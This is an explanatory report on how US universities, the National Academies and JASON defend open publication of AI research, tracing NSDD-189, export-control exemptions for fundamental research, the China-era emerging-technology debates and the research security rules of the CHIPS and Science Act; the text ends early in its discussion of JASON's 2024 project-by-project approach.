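# How US universities and science bodies defend open publication of AI research

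## The 1985 directive and what it protects

The US government defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly. Since 1985, federal policy has left such research unrestricted unless an agency classifies it, and the export rules require no licence to share its results. These rules protect university research on artificial intelligence on the same terms as research in chemistry or geology.

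The US government restricts sales of advanced chips to China but protects the publication of American AI research, which anyone in China can read. Universities, the National Academies (private bodies that advise the government on science) and JASON (an independent group of mostly academic scientists that advises federal agencies) argue that the country gains more from open science than it loses. Critics in Congress and in some agencies say the policy lets China benefit from American work. The dispute is over a Cold War policy centred on a 1985 directive that does not mention AI.

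### The Corson report

By the early 1980s the Soviet Union was running a large, well-organised effort to collect Western technology, and some in Washington wanted tighter control over what American scientists told foreigners. The Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study of the issue, chaired by Dale Corson, president emeritus of Cornell University. In the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), Corson's panel agreed with much of the concern. It found that technology was leaking on a large scale and that Moscow was giving intelligence assignments to some of its exchange visitors.

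The National Academies panel found no documented example, among the cases of serious loss it examined, that resulted directly from open scientific communication. It was confident that legal purchases of equipment, espionage, illegal trading and resale through third countries had together done more damage than open communication had.

This finding covers only near-term military effects, and it compares open science with other channels rather than declaring it harmless. The panel conceded that a lack of documented cases did not show a lack of Soviet intent, and that published basic research had surely helped Soviet science. Part of its reasoning also depended on conditions in the Soviet Union, where weapons designers were conservative and secrecy kept them apart from the researchers best able to understand an American paper. Those conditions may not hold for another country or technology, and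 the panel itself warned that the situation might need to be reexamined.

The other half of the case was that openness benefits science and industry. Scientists who can read each other's work catch errors sooner and find uses for a method in fields its inventors never considered, and good students avoid subjects they cannot discuss freely. In the panel's best example, the free circulation of information about the transistor in the early 1950s gave the American electronics and computer industries an extraordinary start. The panel called this approach "security by accomplishment", in contrast to security by secrecy. It is supported by history and argument rather than measurement, which is one reason the dispute has been so hard to settle.

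The panel did have some concerns, more about people than about papers. People usually learn practical know-how, such as how to manufacture a chip, through long apprenticeship in a laboratory, and seldom from a publication or a short conversation. A foreign visitor working on a project may get that apprenticeship.

Hence the panel's three classes of university research. The largest by far should be free of any restriction. Some work plainly needed classification. Between them lay a small "gray area", and to fall into it a technology had to meet four tests together:

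- it was developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application;
- it had identifiable direct military uses, or was dual-use and involved production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit;
- the United States was the only source, or shared the field only with friendly countries whose controls were as secure.

For such work the panel allowed two restrictions, both by written agreement. The government could bar nationals of designated countries from taking part directly in research it paid for, and it could ask for 60 days to seek changes to a manuscript, though it could not order them. The panel gave parts of microelectronics as its example. It did not apply its tests to AI, but for AI the first test looks easy to meet and the fourth much harder, because research no longer meets the fourth once a rival can do the same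 work unaided.

In 1982, US policy was to help China advance its industrial technology, and the panel remarked in its summary that government restrictions on Chinese students did not reflect that policy.

### NSDD-189, clause by clause

President Reagan responded on 21 September 1985 with *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, better known as NSDD-189 (short for National Security Decision Directive 189). The directive cites Corson's finding that universities were a minor contributor to the loss, but adds that a larger problem "may well develop" as universities, government and industry work more closely together. It then sets policy in a single paragraph.

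The directive defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The word "fundamental" is a little misleading, because applied work qualifies. The directive distinguishes this research from proprietary research and from industrial development, design, production and product use. Normally, a university paper on a new way to train a neural network would count as fundamental research, and a company's unpublished production model would not.

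The directive then states a general policy: "the products of fundamental research" should stay free of restriction "to the maximum extent possible". This is a preference, and the directive gives no test for deciding what is possible.

The clause about classification has more force. Where national security requires control over information from federally funded fundamental research, the directive makes classification the mechanism, and each agency must decide whether classification is appropriate before it makes an award. The timing matters to universities because many refuse secret work, and an early decision lets them decline the project instead of discovering the restriction halfway through.

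The directive's last provision bars agencies from restricting "the conduct or reporting" of unclassified, federally funded fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". In *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (1985), Lewis Branscomb, then chief scientist at IBM, warmly welcomed the directive but identified two "outs" for an agency that wanted control: it could classify the project, or it could use laws that already covered unclassified information, including the export statutes. The second, he wrote, "bears watching". A few months later, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called the exception a loophole. It noted that the memorandum sent to Cabinet officers with the directive stressed agencies' power to control unclassified information under existing statutes and did not mention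 the need for openness.

The directive omits the middle category that Corson's panel proposed for gray-area research. The panel's bar on foreign participants would restrict the conduct of research and its 60-day review would restrict reporting, so under the directive an agency may impose neither on unclassified work unless a statute authorizes it. The panel had wanted contracts to govern the gray area and asked the government not to apply export regulations to it, but Reagan's directive did the reverse, ruling out such contract restrictions and leaving the export statutes in force. JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024) returns to the gray area while upholding the directive's principles.

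The directive also covers less than its reputation suggests. It instructs federal agencies, and its purpose clause and prohibition cover only federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories. Branscomb thought that open research in company laboratories was covered in principle, and the sentence about "the products of fundamental research" is broad enough to give his view some support. But the directive does not stop a company from keeping its own research secret, or a university from agreeing to a private sponsor's secrecy terms. For privately funded AI work, the main protection is in the export rules.

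### The exemption in the export rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover weapons and related technical data.

Under both Commerce and State Department rules, an export can happen without anything leaving the country. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in the text current in August 2026, counts releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export. This is called a "deemed export", and a conversation or a look at the code is enough. Object code, the compiled form that a machine runs, is exempt from this provision. Commerce treats the release as an export to the person's most recent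 country of citizenship or permanent residence, while the State Department considers every citizenship the person holds or has held, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains. US permanent residents and refugees are not foreign persons for this purpose.

Without the fundamental research exemption (the regulations and many universities call it an "exclusion"), these rules would constantly cause difficulty for a laboratory with foreign students. Section 734.8 of the Commerce rules exempts technology and software that arise during, or result from, fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Section 734.7 separately exempts published material, so the research exemption matters mostly in the months before publication, when the group is still discussing ideas and sharing unfinished code. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research meant for publication qualifies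 whether or not a journal ever accepts it.

Research loses the exemption, and its results come under export rules, if a sponsor can forbid publication. A sponsor may still review a manuscript to make sure it does not reveal the sponsor's own confidential information, and may ask for a short delay to protect a patent. Results also come under the rules if the researchers themselves decide to keep them proprietary. For government-funded work, BIS's examples of national security controls include a right to withhold permission to publish, limits on sharing drafts with non-citizens, and limits on non-citizens taking part. Work under such controls qualifies for the exemption only when the researchers have satisfied the controls and are free to publish. A general reminder in a grant that export laws exist does not affect the exemption.

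The arms rules are similar but somewhat blunter. In Oklahoma State University's copy of the text, university research does not count as fundamental research if the university accepts restrictions on publication, or if the government funds the work and attaches specific controls on access and dissemination.

A private sponsor's demand for an all-American team is a less certain case, because BIS's examples of staffing limits all concern government funding. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) takes a cautious approach, telling its researchers that accepting any citizenship-based restriction on the team forfeits the exemption. Much therefore depends on the university office that negotiates contracts, because one careless clause can change the legal position of everyone in the laboratory.

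### Results, conduct and tools

Reagan's directive forbids restrictions on the "conduct or reporting" of research, while the export exemption covers only what the research produces. Universities and regulators have disputed this difference for a quarter of a century. It matters because the know-how that worried Corson's panel passes between people while they are doing the research.

*The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001), a handout from the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association of research universities, describes how the dispute became acute. Congress had moved all satellites, including scientific ones, from the Commerce rules to the arms rules. The State Department then treated only the public data from satellite projects as fundamental research, and treated the hardware and processes used to get the data as military technology. A university might need a licence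 for each foreign student on a space project. COGR reported that some faculty had stopped speaking at conferences abroad and were turning away foreign colleagues, and that NASA had put access restrictions into contracts for unclassified studies of propulsion and turbulence.

COGR argued that the directive already excluded university fundamental research, including participation in it, from export controls. This reading goes too far. The directive never mentions export controls, and COGR's summary omits the directive's exception for statutes, which give the State Department its authority. COGR had a stronger case that the arms rules had narrowed the directive's definition of fundamental research, and that the government was restricting projects it had not classified.

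The Commerce rules now make fairly clear that the exemption does not cover controlled technology or software that researchers receive in order to do their research. However, the University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)* explains that a foreign person in the United States may operate equipment controlled under those rules without a licence, although the technology or source code behind it may require one. A Chinese student can therefore run experiments on a university's AI chips, but may need a licence to read the manufacturer's unpublished design documents.

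The National Academies' *Optimizing the Nation's Investment in Academic Research* (2016) describes the work this checking requires. A major research university may own 100,000 or more instruments and buy thousands each year, and it often has to decide for itself which items are on the control lists, including software packages and repair manuals. If an item is controlled, the university can keep some foreign students away from it, apply for a licence or buy something worse. The committee thought the chilling effect was more serious than the paperwork, because some researchers had dropped projects. It acknowledged that such losses are difficult to document, as Corson's panel had found with losses caused by openness.

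### An AI laboratory under the rules

Suppose a university AI group includes a doctoral student who is a Chinese citizen on a student visa. An unrestricted federal grant funds the project, and the group plans to publish everything. Section 734.8 has no special wording for AI, so its general terms apply.

While the work is under way, the group can show the student its drafts, source code and trial results without a licence, because they arise during fundamental research. If a company lends the group controlled, unpublished source code as a tool, that code remains controlled, and showing it to the student may require a licence.

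The group then submits its paper. Under section 734.7, sending a manuscript to editors and reviewers, including foreign ones, already counts as publication if the authors intend the work to become public on acceptance. Next, the group posts the code on an open website, which also counts as publication. In the version of eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* in force in August 2026, the only exceptions are for certain encryption software and for files that machines can use to make firearms.

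Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, have no separate exception in that section. If the group lets anyone download them and pass them on, they are published and outside the Commerce rules. They must be available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", so weights released under a licence that forbids redistribution might not qualify. If the group keeps the weights proprietary, the rules apply, but the group does not necessarily need a Commerce licence. A January 2025 rule did require one for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but not for open-weight models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Commerce told its officials not to enforce that rule and has since formally repealed it, as Gayed (2026) reports in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion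 Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

If the group signs a contract that lets a company veto publication, the earlier paper, code and weights remain published. But the new work's unpublished technology and source code fall under the Commerce rules from the start, and explaining them to the student is a deemed export to China. The university must now find out whether that needs a licence, which depends on the work and on other parts of the regulations. If it does, the university must get the licence or keep the student off the project. NSDD-189 does not help the university, because no federal agency imposed the restriction. The exemption would still have applied if the company had asked only for a brief delay to file patents. If the company later lifts the veto, the results qualify for the exemption again.

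### The reaffirmations of 2001 and 2010

Universities wanted the directive restated because of the satellite dispute. Reagan had written it as the policy of "this Administration". No successor had revoked it, but COGR wanted the government to affirm it and to rule that the arms regulations did not apply to satellite-related fundamental research at universities.

They got the first of these. On 1 November 2001, seven weeks after the September 11 attacks, Condoleezza Rice, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, wrote to Harold Brown, co-chairman of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who had passed on a technology council's concerns about export controls. Rice (2001), in *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD-189*, called the link between free exchange of ideas and national security "undeniable" and promised that the administration would follow the directive "in the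 interim", while it reviewed its technology controls. She did not address the question of conduct and hardware. The letter was a useful defence of openness at a bad moment, but it settled none of COGR's legal complaint.

The 2010 reaffirmation addressed a problem with the government's own contracting staff. In the Department of Defense memorandum *Fundamental Research* (24 May 2010), Under Secretary Ashton Carter told the military services not to structure or manage unclassified fundamental research awards in ways that made them subject to export controls, or to limits on publication or foreign researchers. Exceptions were to be extremely rare and needed senior management's approval. Restrictions on a main contractor were not to apply to a university doing fundamental research under a subcontract. Carter also required written plans for training and compliance by 30 June.

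Carter said he wanted awards to be consistent across the department and to comply fully with NSDD-189. Aftergood (2010), in *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research*, found it unclear what had prompted the memorandum, particularly as it was nearly identical to one that Carter's predecessor, John Young, had issued in 2008. Carter wrote that he was reinforcing the earlier guidance and addressing "residual issues", which suggests that the first memorandum had not been enough.

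Both memoranda also allowed restrictions on unclassified work on more grounds than the directive they defended. Reagan had allowed such restrictions only where statutes provided for them, and Young and Carter added regulations and executive orders. A president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress. In November 2010 President Obama signed one that created the category of controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is not secret but that rules require agencies to safeguard or withhold.

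## 2018–2020: concern about China and the 2019 JASON report

When Corson's panel reported in 1982, US policy was to help Chinese industry catch up. By 2018 many people in Washington thought China was catching up at American expense, partly through theft and partly through legal access to American laboratories. Congress ordered the Commerce Department to look for new technologies to control. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, asked JASON whether fundamental research should stay as open as it was under Reagan's directive.

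### The "emerging technology" proposal

In August 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which gave the Commerce Department's export rules a permanent legal basis. Unlike earlier export statutes, the Act has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

Section 1758 of the Act, now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, requires the president to lead several agencies in a continuing effort to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how export controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether the controls would be effective. The Commerce Department must then set export controls on the technologies they identify. At a minimum, it must require a licence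 for exports to countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

The section does not mention fundamental research, but it bars Commerce from using the new power against anything described in section 1702(b) of the emergency-powers law. That clause protects publications and other informational materials, with some exceptions. Unpublished university work still depended on Commerce's own regulations for protection.

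Commerce began by requesting comments through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), published on 19 November. The notice listed 14 broad categories in which the agencies might look for specific technologies to control. Its eleven examples under AI covered most of the field, including neural networks, reinforcement learning, computer vision, machine translation, game playing, expert systems and chips. The notice proposed no controls, and Commerce wrote that it did not seek to extend its jurisdiction to fundamental research.

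Companies pay for a good deal of university research, and the exemption does not cover the unpublished technology they often bring to it. Steve Eisner, Stanford's director of export compliance, told Axios that Stanford, Harvard and MIT refuse export-controlled work as a matter of policy, so that students of every nationality can take part in research (*Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research*). If the Commerce Department controlled large parts of AI, these universities would have to give up some industrial projects or abandon the policy.

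Axios also interviewed supporters of the controls, including Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He argued that controls can prolong a US lead when the technology is hard to replicate. That is a sensible condition, but an algorithm is much less likely to meet it than a factory machine.

### What the universities and others asked for

On 10 January 2019, the Association of American Universities (AAU), the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities (APLU), COGR and two other associations jointly sent the main university comment, COGR's *Comment on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2019). It did not discuss AI specifically, but it welcomed the exclusion of fundamental research and asked that any control be "limited to what is necessary to address the specific national security concern". It also asked Commerce to aim controls at particular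 countries and to avoid vague wording such as "capable for use with", which can cover ordinary components.

The associations offered a definition. Commerce would have to show that a technology still in development was essential to national security, and the technology would have to meet four conditions together:

- a specific, identifiable weapon, intelligence or terrorist application requires it;
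- it would give the United States a specific military or intelligence advantage;
- no foreign country has it or is developing it;
- no existing multilateral control covers it.

The condition about foreign development would have excluded almost all of AI from controls. The associations acknowledged that their standards might look like a high bar, but called them a distillation of the Act. In fact the standards went further. The Act tells agencies to take foreign development and harm to American research into account, whereas the associations wanted either one to be enough to stop a control.

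In *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, Jason Matheny (2019), director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considered controls on AI software, chips and chipmaking equipment. He thought software was a poor target because it is easy to copy or steal, and because lawyers would struggle to define the algorithms, weights and datasets that a rule should cover. He expected a vague rule to make careful researchers share too little, while unscrupulous ones would find a way around it. Controls would also make American laboratories less attractive to foreign researchers and to Americans who want to work with them. He made an exception for narrow controls on tools for censorship and mass surveillance.

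Matheny recommended controlling chip-making equipment because firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made more than 90% of it, and it was hard to smuggle or copy. He opposed controls on chips. When the US government stopped Intel from supplying a Chinese supercomputer, China installed its own processors and the machine became the fastest in the world. The US government later restricted advanced chips anyway.

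*Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for ‘Emerging Technologies’* (Schwarber, 2019) reports that Commerce received more than 200 responses. The American Physical Society, the Optical Society and other groups wrote about quantum technology, where they feared the deemed-export rule most. They argued that few people in the world can do the work and that some of those the United States needs are Chinese. IBM favoured a short list of controls but objected that many of Commerce's categories included old technologies used worldwide. Sam Weiss Evans, in *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce*, pointed out that up to four years can pass between identifying a technology and getting other countries to control it too. He advised defining only technologies that the United States could be sure of monopolising for that long, a test that very little in AI would meet.

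In January 2020 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a modest rule, *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020). Berkeley Lab's *Issuance of Export Control Regulations* explained to researchers that the rule covered software for training neural networks to analyse geospatial images only if it had a graphical interface for picking out objects such as vehicles and houses, along with several other features. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020) describes the rule as a temporary measure under a separate procedure, not a control under section 1758.

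Commerce asked for comments in August 2020 on "foundational" technologies, which are mature, already in production and often already on campus. In COGR's *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020), the same five associations asked for the minimum necessary controls. They proposed that, instead of listing technologies, Commerce restrict particular military or intelligence uses and publish the names of the foreign users that worried it. This would be much easier for a laboratory to follow, since checking a name is simpler than deciding whether a piece of software is "foundational", but it would do little about users the government had not identified.

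The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, later criticised Commerce for collecting comments and then failing to draw up the lists the Act required, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*. In 2022, in a proposal about four marine toxins, Commerce stopped distinguishing between emerging and foundational technologies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Proposes New US Export Controls*.

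### The NSF's questions to JASON

The NSF drew up its request on 28 February 2019. Security agencies were saying that the "paradigm has shifted" and that other countries were exploiting the open American system. The NSF wanted to know whether policy should shift as well, and it named AI first among the fields of particular interest for national security. JASON's *Fundamental Research Security* (2019), which the NSF released that December, addresses six questions:

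1. What are the value and the risks of openness in fundamental research?
2. Should the government affirm or modify the principles of scientific openness?
3. Should it control some areas of fundamental research more tightly, and if so which?
4. What controls could it place on particular kinds of information without losing the benefits of openness?
5. What should researchers do to balance openness with national and economic security?
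6. What should funding agencies do?

Eleven named people briefed JASON, including officials from the NSF, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health, university leaders such as Maria Zuber of MIT, and Tobin Smith of AAU, a contact for the associations' letters to Commerce. Unnamed representatives of the intelligence agencies and law enforcement also spoke. The list includes no member of Congress and no one from a company, so JASON heard the case for tighter control mainly from people whose evidence it could not publish.

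Some of that evidence is in a classified appendix. The NSF had asked for this arrangement so that academics could read and discuss the rest, but as a result they cannot check the most specific claims about the threat. JASON was aware of this problem, and described academics who listened to security briefings with "disbelief and derision" and were told, when they asked for proof, that it was secret.

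### The argument about AI

JASON concluded that controlling areas of fundamental research beyond the mechanisms in NSDD-189 was neither feasible nor desirable. AI was its leading example.

JASON did not believe that anyone could draw the boundary around AI that controls on the field would need. Biologists, chemists, physicists, mechanical engineers and social scientists all use AI, and their work overlaps so much that nobody can say where one subject ends. Restricting AI research would therefore affect much of the rest of science.

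Fields also change too quickly for officials to predict which research will matter. JASON pointed out that people move between fields too. A student who trains in materials chemistry may take a job in AI because the job requires analytical and coding skills.

JASON argued that limits on who may work in the field would reduce its supply of talent, even if someone could define the field clearly. Such limits would weaken research that the government had singled out as strategic. JASON gave the example of the Department of Energy's laboratories, which share graduate students and postdoctoral researchers with universities.

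JASON objected to creating a new category of controlled unclassified information (CUI) as a compromise between openness and classification. It found 125 existing CUI categories, including one called "Pesticide Producer Survey", and considerable confusion about what many of them meant. Its more fundamental objection was that nobody can easily tell at the start which results of basic research will prove valuable, so a label applied only after a discovery may come too late. JASON argued that an effective category would have to make broad areas of research "born controlled", meaning that everything in them stays restricted until a reviewer releases it. This would reverse the presumption in Reagan's directive. JASON preferred to keep using classification, with strict protection for narrow areas.

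The argument is convincing against controlling AI as a whole, but weaker against narrower controls. Less than a month after the NSF released the report, Commerce defined one kind of AI software closely enough to write a rule about it. The rule covered a product rather than a line of research, but classifying research also requires officials to decide which AI work is sensitive. COSSA's *New JASON Report Advocates for Project-by-Project Approach to Sensitive Research Security* describes JASON's later recommendation to look at projects one by one. The unpredictability of research is also a reason for caution, because nobody can be sure that publishing a result is safe if its uses can't be foreseen. The claim about talent is the strongest part of the case, and the only part for which JASON had numbers.

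### Who studies and who stays

JASON reported that American universities had 8,627 US and 7,883 international full-time graduate students in computer science in 1995. By 2015 they had 12,539 US and 45,970 international students, so nearly four in five came from abroad. These figures are more than a decade old and cover all of computer science, not just AI.

JASON also wrote that 83% of Chinese doctoral graduates in science and engineering had a "definite" commitment to stay in the United States, but "definite" appears to be a mistake. In the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Postgraduation plans of U.S. S&E doctorates on temporary resident visas* (2026), 81.8% of Chinese graduates from 2016–19 planned to stay, but only 54.2% had a definite job or postdoctoral post. Among 2020–23 graduates, the share planning to stay fell to 78.7%, while the share with a definite job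 or post rose to 60.1%.

Where people later lived is better evidence than their plans at graduation. *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, 2026) gives the share still in the country in February 2023, and an earlier release from the center allows a comparison.

| Doctoral graduates on temporary visas | About 5 years after graduation | About 10 years after graduation |
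|---|---|---|
| Chinese, earlier release | 88% | 81% |
| Chinese, 2023 | 83% | 85% |
| Computer and mathematical sciences, all nationalities, earlier release | 79% | 63% |
| Computer and mathematical sciences, all nationalities, 2023 | 75% | 76% |

About 13,150 of the 15,800 Chinese who earned doctorates in the academic years 2017–19 were still in the United States in 2023, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. JASON had warned that higher salaries in China and a less welcoming America might start to draw people home. The fall in the five-year rate is consistent with that warning, but the rise in the ten-year rate is not. The statistics cannot yet show whether graduates from 2020 onwards have stayed.

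JASON's premise has held up well so far. A ban on Chinese doctoral students would mainly have kept out people who went on to work in the United States. But stay rates do not measure how much know-how those who left took home, or how much those who stayed still share with colleagues in China.

### The problems JASON conceded, and its remedy

JASON took the security agencies' concerns seriously. It described a situation that "appears to be worsening" and judged that China's efforts were probably the largest and best organised of any country's. It found problems with transparency, hidden commitments and a lack of reciprocity in collaborations. It also gave up an older argument for exchange, that educating foreign students in American values would change their home countries, because it saw few signs of this happening.

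JASON sorted improper methods of influence into reward, deception, coercion and theft, and thought deception was the most widespread. Some contracts under Chinese recruitment programmes forbade researchers to tell their American universities about them, so the other party could threaten to expose a researcher who had signed one and kept it secret. Some professors ran a second laboratory abroad without their university's knowledge. Alex Joske, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, had used co-authorship records to identify 188 scholars in the United States with links to foreign military institutions. Several JASON members had heard that student networks were advising visa applicants not to mention an interest in AI.

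JASON was more cautious about theft. Some of its members had seen foreign scholars pass on sensitive information from their own research groups. But JASON also thought security officials had sometimes mistaken ordinary academic sharing for theft, for example when a professor helps a former postdoctoral researcher set up a laboratory abroad.

The JASON report's main remedy was disclosure of commitments and conflicts of interest. Universities and agencies had traditionally defined research misconduct as fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. JASON wanted them to treat a failure to disclose as a presumptive breach of research integrity, with similar penalties, which can include dismissal and a bar on federal grants. Foreign scholars would declare their affiliations, their courses and the full terms of their funding. American researchers would declare foreign positions and support, and submit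 the whole contract if they joined a talent programme. Before starting a foreign collaboration, they would also work through questions about who was paying, who would control publication and how a participant could leave.

JASON concluded that its proposed measures would do little harm if the intelligence agencies were wrong and there was no serious threat, since honest disclosure is good for universities anyway. It did not ask whether the measures would be enough if the threat were worse than the agencies believed.

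Disclosure rules can expose a hidden contract, but they don't prevent a researcher in Beijing from downloading an American paper, or a student who declares everything from taking home five years of laboratory experience. Both are lawful. In AI, where many groups post their papers and code for anyone to use, more knowledge may well reach China through lawful reading than through hidden contracts.

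JASON did not measure what China gains this way. It said the scale and scope of the whole problem remained "poorly defined", and it based its confidence that the benefits of openness outweighed the harms on what the United States gains. It did observe that China already published more than any other country in AI and was a world leader in the field. A defender of openness could argue that such a country has less to learn from American papers and more to teach, while a critic could argue that American openness helped China reach that position, and JASON's evidence does not settle the question.

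### The NSF's response

The National Science Foundation's press release, *NSF releases JASON report on research security*, said the study "affirms the scope and scale of the threat". This is hard to reconcile with JASON's finding that the threat's scale and scope were poorly defined. AAU's *NSF-Commissioned JASON Report Recommends Broadening the Scope of 'Research Integrity'* welcomed the report's defence of NSDD-189 and described its disclosure proposals as something the whole scientific community should be able to support.

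On 2 March 2020 the NSF announced that it agreed with JASON's recommendations. It had already clarified that grant applicants must report all their sources of research support. It also created a post for a chief of research security strategy and policy. Rebecca Keiser, who had helped commission the study and had briefed JASON, took the job.

*NSF Responds to JASON Research Security Report* (Ambrose, 2020) reported caveats to the agreement. The NSF did not accept that research integrity could cover every case, because its inspector general had referred some to the Justice Department as possible civil or criminal offences. On NSDD-189, it said its governing board had strongly reaffirmed the directive's principles in 2018, but added that some data might need protection for "national, military, or economic security purposes". It did not say that this protection would be classification, so its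 wording left room for a new category between classified and unrestricted research, which JASON had advised against.

On a press call that week, Kelvin Droegemeier, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the government was still discussing whether to reaffirm or revise the directive and had not made any decisions.

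## 2021–2024: the CHIPS and Science Act and the 2024 JASON report

President Trump left NSDD-189 unchanged. On 14 January 2021, six days before his first term ended, he issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which set a government-wide policy on research security, meaning the protection of research from misappropriation and foreign government interference. In it he accused some governments, including China's, of failing to show "a reciprocal dedication to open scientific exchange".

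Much of the memorandum followed the approach JASON had recommended in 2019. Applicants for federal research money had to disclose their other support, including free laboratory space or staff. Agencies had to keep their own research personnel out of foreign talent programmes, through which governments recruit scientists working abroad. Under later guidance, universities with more than $50 million a year in federal research money had to run their own security programmes. As the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) points out, these policies deal with researchers' relationships and behaviour, not the content of their work.

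### Rules on people, money and partners

In August 2022 Congress wrote much of this policy into the CHIPS and Science Act, best known for its subsidies to chip factories. The research security provisions are now in the U.S. Code under *The Public Health and Welfare*. All but one of the main provisions concern people, money or partners.

| Section of the Act | What it provides | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
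| 10331, 10332, 10336 | The NSF must keep a research security office, with a chief and at least four other full-time posts, which may assess the risks of grant applications | People and partners |
| 10632 | Researchers named in a federal grant application must certify, then and in each year of the award, that they are not in a malign foreign talent programme | People |
| 10633 | Agencies may demand researchers' foreign contracts, and may remove a person or cut funding if a contract interferes with the funded work or duplicates it | People, money and partners |
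| 10634 | Named researchers must complete security training in the year before they apply | People |
| 10339A | Universities with Confucius Institutes, Chinese-funded centres for language and culture, lose NSF money unless they get a waiver | Partners |
| 10339B | Universities must report to the NSF each year any support of $50,000 or more, including gifts and contracts, from sources associated with countries of concern | Money |
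| 10339 | The NSF must plan how to identify research areas that may involve access to CUI or classified information | Possibly publication |

The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, plus any that the Secretary of State adds, according to AAU's *The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 (H.R. 4346) Research Security Provisions* (2022). The Act also prohibits agencies from applying their research security policies in ways that discriminate by race, ethnicity or national origin.

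A talent programme is "malign" if it has a suspect sponsor and pays a researcher in exchange for certain things, such as handing over unpublished American results, recruiting trainees or hiding the arrangement from an employer. In 2024 the majority staff of the House Select Committee on China called the Defense Department's five-entry list of dangerous talent programmes "wildly underinclusive". But a programme sponsored by a country of concern, or by an organisation based in one, can count as malign without being on the list, so the omissions matter less than they seem to.

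Under Section 10632, as codified, agencies' talent-programme policies may not stop researchers from publishing or presenting scientific information "not otherwise controlled under current law", joining open and reciprocal international projects, or advising foreign students. These protections do not apply if an institution or talent programme on the Defense Department's lists funds, organises or manages the activity. The NSF later went further by banning funding for work with listed entities, which are foreign organisations that a US agency has named as security risks.

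The government's standard disclosure forms cover senior researchers but typically leave out graduate students, although students do much of the work and may gain the practical know-how that worried Corson's panel. The Congressional Research Service says including them is difficult in practice because a grant application often doesn't name the students who will work on the project.

Nobody has measured whether the rules prevent much harm. The Congressional Research Service cites evidence of fewer than ten documented cases of espionage involving US universities between 2000 and 2020, but that count misses undetected cases and lawful transfers of knowledge. COGR, an association that would like fewer requirements, surveyed 26 institutions in 2022 and projected that complying with the disclosure requirements would cost research institutions more than $50 million in the first year.

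Agencies have been slow to carry out the Act. It gave them a year to require training, but the NSF's requirement took effect only in December 2025, according to AAU's *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026). In February 2026 universities were still waiting for agencies to implement certification of their security programmes. AAU and APLU have cited such delays to argue that Congress should see how the existing rules work before adding more.

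### The provision that could reach publication

Section 10339 of the CHIPS and Science Act directs the NSF to identify areas of research that may involve controlled unclassified information (CUI) or classified information, and to take care in granting access to it. The section creates no new restriction, but if the NSF applied CUI rules to a project's results, the researchers could no longer publish them freely.

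The section refers to AI only indirectly, through the Act's "key technology focus areas", which include artificial intelligence and machine learning, according to Nextgov's *NSF releases new framework for ensuring security in scientific research* (2024). By including AI in that list, Congress made it both a priority for the NSF and a candidate for closer scrutiny.

Neither section 10339 nor the provisions on the NSF's security office, talent programmes, contracts and training mention NSDD-189, although several cite NSPM-33. The Congressional Research Service considers the resulting policies generally consistent with NSDD-189.

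The fiscal 2023 appropriations bill went further, directing the NSF to work with the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence on a list of all the "open source research capabilities" it funded that were "known or suspected to have an impact on foreign military operations", and to update the list at least once a year. "Suspected" is a low threshold that a general method in computer vision could easily meet.

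The National Academies study *Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage* (2022) argued against relying on lists of this kind. It concluded that the United States could no longer expect to keep its lead mainly by identifying and controlling specific, narrow technologies. One reason was that most modern applications depend on highly integrated platforms used worldwide. The open-source software that researchers in many countries use to build neural networks fits that description well. The study also attributed American leadership to the quality and openness of the country's research. Its conclusion concerns the main strategy and leaves room for particular controls.

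### JASON's case for judging projects

The NSF asked JASON how to meet the requirements of section 10339 and the appropriations bill. In several of its questions, the NSF assumed there would be a list of sensitive research areas. In *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise*, JASON advised the NSF to assess each project when a researcher applies for funding, rather than keep a comprehensive list.

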